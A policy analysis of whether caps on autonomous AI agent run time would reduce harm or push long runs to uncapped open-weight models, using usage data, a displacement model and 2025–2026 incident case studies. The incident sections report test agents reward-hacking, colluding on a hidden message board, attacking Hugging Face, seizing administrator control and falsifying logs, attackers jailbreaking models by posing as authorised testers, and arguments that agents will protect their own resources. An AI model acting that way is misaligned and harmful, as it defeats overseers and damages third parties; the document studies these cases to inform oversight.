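Western governments can more easily restrict who uses Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Such an order works on government departments and could work on large companies, which have purchasing rules and auditors. It would do little to stop a person from running a model at home on two graphics cards, and it would not limit how long an agent runs.

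China is in the best position to control these releases. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the weights and other core technology of models that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. No DeepSeek or Z.ai model is that large, so the draft would cover those companies' current models only through the vaguer top-ten test.

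China's draft export controls would not cover access to a model through an API, but they would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, according to a commerce ministry statement reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Publishing weights openly would qualify for an automatic licence, however, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public.

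So far, the draft has added a registration step but hasn't stopped releases. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, even though the controls were still a draft in mid-November, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed their registration for open releases within a week, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules are final, so the draft may even speed up releases for a while.

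Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. Both readings fit a July speech in which President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for security and controllability.

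The draft would also restrict some agent technology, depending partly on how deep a task the agent can carry out and how often it succeeds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that being an agent isn't enough to trigger the controls. This restriction comes closer than any of the other rules to regulating agents by how much they can do alone, but it governs transfers of the technology to other countries, so a Chinese operator could still run the same agent for a week.

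### What the US and China have said about open weights

An agreement between the two countries could cover most of the leading developers of both open and closed models. According to The Wire China's article, open models also suit such an agreement because each side can download and test the other's models without having to trust anyone.

Earlier in 2026, the talks seemed to be heading that way. Around the May summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Malay Mail (2026). Taken literally, that aim conflicts with open release, since any group can download published weights. AI Safety in China noted that the Chinese announcement did not specify what the talks would cover. Brookings listed the approach to open-source models among the issues the two sides needed to address.

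By autumn, the public agenda had moved to other subjects. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these reported agreements covers open weights or how long agents may run.

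The exchange on testing could still lead there, because a shared view of which tests a model should pass before release would matter most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that developers' duties before release are the natural next topic, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Binding limits look much less likely. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that Beijing tends to see American proposals for restrictions as a trap. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

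## Do caps only move long autonomous use to people who ignore them?

If a cap binds only some providers, customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. Suppose every large provider stopped agents after two hours without a human check. A customer who wanted an eight-hour run could use a model host with no limit, or download a model and run it at home. The agent would do the same work, but the run would be more dangerous because nobody else could pause it and perhaps nobody would keep records.

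This is the displacement argument against caps. It rests on four assumptions:

- Many customers want runs that are longer than the cap.
- Other suppliers or downloadable models can do the work nearly as well.
- Switching costs little money or effort.
- A long run outside the cap is at least as risky as the same run was at the provider.

A cap will drive away some customers but not all, and whether it does more harm than good depends on how many leave.

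### How much displacement can a cap survive?

Suppose a cap ends 100 units of long unattended use at providers, where a unit might be one overnight run. A share $d$ of those units moves outside the cap. The operators of the rest either give up the long run or have a person check on it. Each unit that moves carries $k$ times the risk it carried at the provider. If the units that stay carry no risk, then

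$$\frac{\text{harm after the cap}}{\text{harm before the cap}} = d \times k$$

Harm falls only if $d \times k$ is below 1. If a run is three times as risky outside and a fifth of runs move, the cap cuts harm by 40%. If two-fifths move, it raises harm by 20%. The table shows the change in harm for other combinations.

| Share that moves ($d$) | Half the risk outside ($k$ = 0.5) | Same risk ($k$ = 1) | Twice the risk ($k$ = 2) | Three times the risk ($k$ = 3) |
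|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −90% | −80% | −60% | −40% |
| 0.4 | −80% | −60% | −20% | +20% |
| 0.8 | −60% | −20% | +60% | +140% |

The formula somewhat overstates the cap's benefit, because an agent that a person checks every two hours can still do damage between checks. If capped runs keep a fifth of their original risk, the 40% cut in risk shrinks to 24%, and the cap starts to increase total risk when 29% of the runs move, instead of 33%.

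The main reason $k$ would be above 1 is that the provider can no longer monitor a run that has moved. A provider can pause a hosted session, close an account and give its logs to investigators. It can't do this with a downloaded model, and the operator can also strip out the model's refusals. But moving a run removes only the safeguards that the provider was actually using. A business with a zero-retention contract therefore loses fewer safeguards by leaving than an individual subscriber does, because the provider could hardly monitor the business's agents anyway.

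$k$ could be below 1 because open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones and seem to do worse on long tasks. A weaker agent is less likely to break out of a sandbox or attack a company's network, but it may be more likely to delete the wrong files. Moving long autonomous use to open-weight models could therefore reduce the catastrophic risks that Osogami wanted caps to prevent while increasing ordinary accidents.

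A customer can also switch from one closed provider to another, which would change the risk very little. If $k$ is 1, displacement can cancel the benefit of a cap but can't raise the risk above what it was before the cap.

### Where did OpenClaw's users go?

Providers have not capped run time for customers who write their own scaffolds, so the closest evidence comes from other restrictions they imposed in 2026. One of these affected OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold that Kirgis and colleagues used for their research agents. Many people ran it all day as a personal assistant through their Claude subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), a single OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use computation that would cost $1,000 to $5,000 through the API.

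In mid-February, Google blocked some subscribers who used OpenClaw with its Gemini models, according to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. A few days later, Anthropic changed its terms to allow subscription logins only with Claude Code and its chat product. The same day, OpenAI employees told OpenClaw users they were welcome to use OpenAI's plans, as Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* noted with some irony. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had just announced that he was joining OpenAI.

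Anthropic began enforcing the rule against OpenClaw on 4 April. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way people used these tools and had to manage its capacity. Anthropic now says its advertised usage limits for individual plans assume ordinary use of Claude Code and its own package for developers. The rule was about cost, but the people it affected were running agents for hours or days at a time, and a run-time cap would affect them too.

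Those users had several options, and the risk was different in each:

- They could keep using OpenClaw with Claude and pay for what they used. Some reported costs 10 to 50 times higher. Anthropic would still receive the requests, so $k$ would be about 1.
- They could move to Claude Code, which their subscription still covered. Anthropic can time runs there, so it would see more than before and $k$ could be below 1.
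- They could take up OpenAI's offer and keep OpenClaw. Another large provider would then receive the requests.
- They could connect OpenClaw to an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, either at a model host or on their own machines.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people chose each option. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations at the time, but not how many used Claude. In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described angry replies to an Anthropic product manager's post, some from people who claimed to be switching to OpenAI's Codex. People who complain in public may not be typical, and they don't always leave.

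Anthropic had by then partly reversed the rule by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit to spend on tools such as OpenClaw. OpenAI was offering new business customers two months of free Codex use. A provider that introduced a strict cap alone would probably face similar competition. If the largest closed providers adopted the same cap together, users would lose their easiest alternative but could still switch to open-weight models.

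Data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, provides some evidence about the open-weight option. In the last full week of March, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 9.9 trillion tokens, up 34% from the week before, while American models processed 3.0 trillion, up 2% (Li, *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*). The article attributes the surge in the use of Chinese models to OpenClaw, so OpenClaw's users were already sending a lot of work to those models before Anthropic began to enforce its rule.

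The growth also started too early for Anthropic's change of terms to explain it. Park, writing for Forkast, reports CNBC's finding that Chinese models had at least 30% of business traffic on OpenRouter in every week from 8 February, up from an average of 11% over the previous twelve months. Anthropic published its new terms more than a week after that date. However, it had already acted against another scaffold, OpenCode, so its restrictions could have affected traffic before the February announcement.

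OpenRouter's data has a more basic problem as a test of displacement. It doesn't include OpenClaw use through Claude subscriptions, which went directly to Anthropic. If one of those subscribers moved to DeepSeek through OpenRouter, the data would show a new customer for DeepSeek and no loss for Anthropic. Subscribers who moved to an OpenAI subscription or a model run at home wouldn't appear in the data.

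Price alone could explain much of the growth. DeepSeek V4 Flash is priced at $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 at $5.00, about 36 times as much (Fortune, 2026). In June, the Korean outlet Digital Today linked the gap between Chinese and American models on OpenRouter to American companies giving up flat-rate plans. Losing a flat rate greatly raises the price for someone whose agent works all day. A run-time cap leaves the price unchanged and takes a few minutes of the user's attention, so it should drive away fewer people.

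### What happened when Fable 5 disappeared?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script calling the API periodically to see when it would stop working, lost access just before 7 p.m. in California (Willison 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

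This is a better natural experiment than the OpenClaw rule because everyone lost the model within hours, for a reason unrelated to demand. Anthropic suggested that there were close substitutes, saying that the ability that had worried the government was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a personal analysis of OpenRouter's data, tracked how much text customers sent to each developer's models. The table shows the percentage shares. Fable 5 was available only in the week beginning 9 June.

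| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google together | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi together | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |

The other rows don't give much support to the analysis's conclusion that Z.ai's GLM models took most of the share Anthropic lost. Z.ai gained 6.7 points after the suspension, but the four other Chinese developers together lost 8.5, so the combined share of all five fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, and its early customers may mostly have come from other cheap models. Anthropic's share was also only 1.5 points lower at the end of the month than in the week before Fable 5's release.

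The figures for Z.ai are also rough. The weekly table lists its share as zero in early June, but daily data in the same analysis shows its older GLM-5.1 model processing about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total.

The daily data also shows GLM-5.1's traffic rising from 50 billion tokens on 15 June to 345 billion on 17 June, then dropping to 67 billion two days later, when GLM-5.2 replaced it. Developers may have tried one model and then the other, or software may have rerouted their requests automatically. If software rerouted them, work can move to another supplier without anyone deciding to switch.

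Vercel, an American company, runs a similar gateway for businesses. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that, over four days before the suspension, customers sent 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 they sent to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 came back in July, its daily traffic returned almost exactly to the earlier level. But Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel takes this to mean that the work returned but the customers were different.

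That may be too strong, because customers had only four days to try Fable 5 in June and a whole month in July, so most of July's users would have been new even if every early user had returned. The figures do show that the suspension did little lasting damage to demand, since Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway by the end of July.

The suspension is better evidence about removing a model than about capping how long agents run. Customers who lost Fable 5 could stay with Anthropic and use Opus 4.8 for as long as they liked. Most had used Fable 5 for only a few days and could expect it back. Under a permanent cap on all of a provider's models, customers would have to accept the checks or go elsewhere.

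### Are the substitutes close and is switching cheap?

A business that buys models through a gateway can switch between them easily, and Vercel says it takes changing one line of code. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their traffic to different models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, its largest workloads use more than 30 models on average. These customers would need little reason to move a long job to a model with no cap. Moving it to their own hardware would cost much more, at least for the largest models.

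Whether the substitutes are good enough depends on the work. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers in July, yet Anthropic still received 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway. It received more than 80% of the spending on programming agents, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of their tokens. Businesses wouldn't pay so much more if they thought DeepSeek could do the same job.

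Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because tests are an imperfect guide to real work. A low price per token can also suggest a larger saving than users get on a finished task. In *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

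But the gap has been closing quickly at Vercel. Open-weight models rose from 11% of its tokens in April to 36% in July, and from under 4% of its spending in June to 8.6% in July. Nearly all of the extra spending went to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which their developers built for long agent work. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models reached 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August. That figure may not be strictly comparable with the monthly ones, because Vercel's monthly reports count only four developers that serve their own models.

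Customers have been leaving for cheaper models all year, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can't prevent displacement by declining to impose a cap. If 62% of a gateway's traffic has already moved because of price, a cap by the closed providers would cover a smaller share of use than it would have in April, and would cause less of the movement.

Most of this traffic has moved to model hosts and to the developers' own APIs, which still receive every request. Cloutier and colleagues report that the host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API did at the end of March. A host can refuse requests and may keep logs, so $k$ should be lower there than on an operator's own machine. A rule covering a few of the largest hosts would also reach much of the work that had moved.

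### What age checks did to adult websites

Economists can measure displacement much better when they can follow the same people before and after a rule takes effect. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are over 18. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked access from almost all of those states. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and kept operating there.

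Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults. They compared people in states where Pornhub had shut down with people in states where it hadn't, over the 16 weeks before each shutdown and the eight weeks after. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites before the rule:

- 50 were on sites that ignored the law, so the rule never affected them.
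- 30 continued on sites that had complied, mostly through software that hides a user's location.
- 10 moved from sites that had complied to sites that hadn't.
- 10 stopped.

The sites that complied had 50 of the original hours. Of those, 30 continued despite the rule, 10 moved and 10 stopped. So 80% of the activity the rule was supposed to affect carried on, which sounds like strong support for the displacement argument.

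But the people who got around the block stayed on the same site. In the simple model, they carry about the same risk as before, so $k$ is 1 for them, and only the 10 hours that moved carry a different risk. Harm after the rule, compared with harm before it, is then

$$\frac{30 + 10k}{50}$$

Total harm would stay the same if the sites that ignored the law were twice as harmful per hour ($k = 2$). It would rise by 20% if they were three times as harmful, and fall by 20% if they were no worse. A customer who gets around a provider's time limit but keeps using its service resembles this last case, since the provider still sees the requests.

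*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws through Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, searches for the main site that didn't had risen by 48.1%, and searches for location-hiding software had risen by 23.6%. These percentages have different starting points, so they don't show how much activity moved in total. The browsing records can show that, and they suggest that many people who stopped searching for the blocked site were still visiting it.

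Brown and colleagues found that nearly all of the hours that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already popular. They also looked at more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful shift to them. If operators behaved similarly, most of those who left a capped provider would go to another well-known supplier, and few would go to an obscure one or set up their own machine.

Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub complied because it was the market leader and had already been through a scandal over illegal videos. The other two were less well known, and states weren't sure they could sue foreign companies. Pornhub's owner is also foreign, so being abroad can't be the whole explanation. A large American model provider is in a similar position to Pornhub, while a small host abroad is more like XVideos.

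The comparison has limits. The panel consists mostly of desktop computers and leaves out private browsing, and eight weeks may be too short for people to settle into new habits. Brown and colleagues also infer the use of location-hiding software from time still spent on the blocked site. More importantly, Pornhub shut everyone out, while an autonomy cap lets an agent continue once a person has looked at its work, so users have much less reason to leave. On the other hand, people who run agents overnight probably know more about computers than the average visitor to an adult site, and some have a business that depends on the work.

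### Careless and determined operators

Most users would have no reason to move, because they would never reach the cap. A typical Claude Code turn takes less than a minute. But the 100 units in the model come from the few people who do reach the cap. They use agents the most and know the most about them, so they are the most able to switch. A cap could therefore drive away a large part of the long runs it was meant to control, even if it affected almost no customers.

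Users would probably keep a default time limit about as often as they keep Claude Code's approval prompts, and it would protect beginners best. Claude Code asks people to approve actions unless they tell it not to, and even experienced users still approve some by hand in more than half of their sessions.

Companies with something to lose also tend to obey. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the order, which covered only foreign nationals. A bank or hospital that must show an auditor how it supervises its agents is unlikely to move them to an unknown host to avoid a check every few hours.

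A company that changes models doesn't have to abandon the cap either. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was using an open-weight model in June, and any of them could keep a two-hour timer in its own scaffold, whichever model it called. Traffic figures identify the model a company uses but not whether anyone is checking the agent's work. A check required by law, and not just by a provider's terms, would still apply after the company switched models.

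These replies describe operators who are careless more than opposed to limits. The Cursor user whose agent got stuck and ran for a whole weekend asked for a limit. A cap would have helped that person with almost no downside. But a cap would not stop an operator who is determined to keep an agent running and willing to switch suppliers.

The simple model misses this difference because it uses one average for everyone. As an invented example, suppose 90 of the 100 units belong to careless operators and carry one point of risk each, and 10 belong to determined operators and carry five points each. After the cap, a tenth of the careless units and nine-tenths of the determined ones move outside it.

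| | Careless operators | Determined operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the cap | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Risk after, if runs outside are twice as risky | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Risk after, if runs outside are three times as risky | 27 | 135 | 162 |

Only 18 of the 100 units move, so the simple formula predicts that the cap will cut harm by 64% if runs outside are twice as risky, and by 46% if they are three times as risky. When the two groups are calculated separately, the cap cuts harm by 23% in the first case and raises it by 16% in the second. Harm from careless operators falls sharply in both cases, but in the second the increase from determined operators is larger, because they were more dangerous to begin with and nearly all of them leave.

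The example may be unfair to the cap, because the most dangerous operators may not be using the large providers. Someone who wants to attack a company's network already has a reason to use an open-weight model, since closed providers block much of that work, and a cap can't displace someone who has already left. The determined operators it does drive away would then mostly be those with legitimate long jobs, such as a small software company that doesn't want to wake someone at 2 a.m. to approve the next step. They would be less likely to do serious damage and easier for the large providers to keep.

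A provider could keep many of these customers by making the check less burdensome. It could let a verified customer schedule the reviews for working hours, or approve an extension in advance for an agent that can only read files. Each exception would weaken the cap a little for customers who stay, but a strict cap gives no protection from their agents if it drives them to a host that keeps no records.

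## Which recorded incidents involved operators a cap could have reached?

In most of the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, a large company ran the model and could have set some time limit, but a limit would have prevented the damage in few of them. OpenAI's staff had looked into its agents' behaviour before the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they let the tests continue. The spies who used Claude Code were already checking on it every few hours. Other attackers used open-source scaffolds, so they would have controlled any timer themselves.

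### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI approved the restart of a test of its models' hacking ability and launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, as OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other on an internal service.

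*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents went on to use the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

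The times in the table come from the two reports and from Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since the board began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board | 0 |
| 9 July, morning | It passes its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget | 10 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet | 35 |
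| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives the agents confidential data | 54 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 65 |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment | 75 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could recover | 111 |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents and estimated that they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents still ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

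OpenAI could have enforced a cap. It ran the model and the test environment, could end any run, and employed the people responsible. It had given each agent a limited budget, though some budgets were large enough for several days of work.

Shorter runs would probably have helped. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its environment and join the message board. The first disclosure of Hugging Face's data came 54 hours after the first message on the main board, so if a rule had stopped the whole test every 24 hours for review, a person would have checked it twice before the attack succeeded.

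A separate cap on each agent would have done much less. The agent that set up the board handed its research to a successor after ten hours, and agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July joined in quickly because they could read the existing results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system.

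Osogami's extended rule, which counts the actions of cooperating agents together, was written for this situation. But someone has to know that the agents are cooperating to apply it, and OpenAI believed it was running thousands of separate tests.

Reviewing the work would also have been very hard. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had needed a check every eight hours, OpenAI's staff would have had to do 150 checks an hour, day and night. A single agent's record often ran to many millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computation to analyse some 1,300 of these records, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

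The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the log misrepresent what happened. These were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

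The strongest reason to doubt that a cap would have worked is that people did check on the agents. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already passing messages. On-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service, and an investigation found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. It says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. A cap that prompted a human review would still have depended on the reviewer recognizing the problem.

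Something close to a cap took effect by accident. When many agents stopped at once on 12 July, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues' analysis identified as the main coordinators were gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Nobody has explained the stop, although the investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs. The stop suggests that ending many runs together can break up a group even if its notes survive. However, it came more than nine hours after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the agents had found nothing there to help them cheat, so they might have lost interest anyway.

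A run-time limit might also change how agents behave as it approaches. Some agents on the board recruited others that had little budget left, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group's benefit. Every cap would regularly leave agents with little budget.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover tests and training. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for. The new procedure still addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than a timer would, because staff are now expected to pause the work when they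 are unsure.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A legal cap on developers' own agents could reach all of these cases.

### Attackers who used a provider's model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. The attackers built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually, and they told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

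In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person spent five to 20 minutes. An eight-hour cap would not have interrupted either. A two-hour cap would have made the attackers return once or twice more during the longer runs to let Claude continue. Session timeouts would not have hindered the attackers, because the framework kept Claude's working context across sessions that spanned several days.

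A cap relies on the person who steps in to restrain the agent. In this case, the people who would have stepped in were the attackers, who chose the targets and decided what to steal. Anthropic could have timed and paused the runs, but pausing would have returned control to the attackers. Anthropic removed their control by banning their accounts over ten days as it identified each one.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A provider that can measure long runs may therefore catch more attackers even if it never stops a run for being long.

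Claude's errors also kept people involved. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. As agents become more reliable, attackers will have less reason to check, and a cap might interrupt more of their work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out or directed the operation, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, bulk data theft followed within hours of first access. An eight-hour cap might have allowed both. A separate operation took more than 2,100 sets of access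 tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. That operation would have exceeded most proposed caps, though its operators could have approved an extension.

The same criminals stole a company's key to an AI provider's API and used it against other victims for about three weeks. Any penalty for running agents too long would have fallen on the company. An alert about unusual overnight use might have helped it much more, and a provider can send one without knowing which requests belong to which run.

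### Attackers with open-source scaffolds

In July 2026, attackers used agents against Taiwan's government in 12 waves over four days, according to Taipei Times (2026). Dream Security, the Israeli security company that discovered the operation, says the attackers combined two open-source agent scaffolds, Hermes and OpenClaw, into one system. TaiwanPlus' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Tools To Target Taiwan* reports that the system mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Internal messages in simplified Chinese suggested a link to China.

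The public account comes almost entirely from Dream Security, which sells defences against such attacks. TaiwanPlus says the Ministry of Digital Affairs declined to comment on the breach, but *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from another security company, Tenable, says the ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without naming a state behind it. Taipei Times says this may be the first disclosed fully autonomous AI attack on a government, but CyberScoop notes that people had to adjust the system. Dream Security itself says such a system needs careful tuning as well as a model to work.

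Only the attackers could have put a timer in either scaffold. They got round the model's safety training by presenting the work as authorised testing, as the spies had done with Claude. If a provider served the model, it could have spotted the pattern and closed the account, but if the attackers ran the model themselves, no company received the requests. Either way, the 12 waves in four days averaged one every eight hours, so the attackers could have kept each wave within an eight-hour cap and started the next by hand.

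Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a record of an attacker running a DeepSeek model in Hermes. The attacker had added instructions for bypassing safety training and finding exposed systems. In one session, on 7 May 2026, Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the first task. The operator may have given some, but the session is closer than the espionage case to the situation caps are meant for, in which an agent works alone after one instruction.

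A cap on DeepSeek's API would have reached this operator only if the operator sent requests to that API, and the operator could have switched to another host or a private machine for the next session. Hermes and OpenClaw are also free to download. Anthropic says that public attack frameworks reproduce much of what the 2025 spies had to build themselves, and that every class of attacker it investigated now works in a similar way.

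### Accidents of ordinary users

In February 2026, an agent deleted the email of a researcher at Meta. A time limit is a poor defence against that kind of accident, because a program can delete thousands of messages in minutes, and even a one-hour cap would alert the owner only after the inbox was empty. A scaffold that asked before each deletion, or a mail service that kept deleted messages for a month, would have protected the researcher better.

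Requiring approval for irreversible actions is also less of a burden than it sounds. In Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, fewer than one in a hundred appeared irreversible, so an agent could work all night and need only a few decisions from its owner. The owner could make them in the morning, though the actions would have to wait until then.

Some accidents happen because an agent runs too long, as with the Cursor user's agent that got stuck for a whole weekend, and a default time limit would cut those runs short. Most losses of this kind are probably small and unreported, because a user who loses a few files may not tell anyone and a company that loses a database has reasons to keep quiet.

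### Agents that pay their own way

Every agent in these incidents had an operator, even if the operator didn't know what the agent was doing. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that agents without operators are coming. He draws on a 2026 paper by the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors, who call such agents "self-sovereign". These agents would earn money, pay for the machines they run on and belong to nobody. Ball lists four of the paper's traits, and the table compares them with what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

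| Trait of a self-sovereign agent | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|
| Operational independence: it decides what to do | Partly: they chose their own methods and attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, but they were still trying to pass OpenAI's test |
| Resource autonomy: it obtains and pays for computing power | Barely: they used other people's accounts and ran code on other organisations' machines, including Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's computers ran the model |
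| Distributed presence: it can move its weights from one supplier to another | No sign of it: they did not copy their weights |
| Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour and makes its own tools | Yes: they built and shared tools for days |

Ball similarly calls the agents rogue but not sovereign, because someone at OpenAI could always have switched off the machines. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the model that had driven the attack.

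Ball argues that such agents are inevitable. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to protect its money, computing power and copies, even if it isn't conscious, because losing them would stop it from reaching the goal. Better training might remove this tendency from one company's models, but nobody can impose that training on every developer in the world. Ball also says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release groups of such agents. He concludes that banning open-weight models would not prevent this, and that more open models might help people defend themselves.

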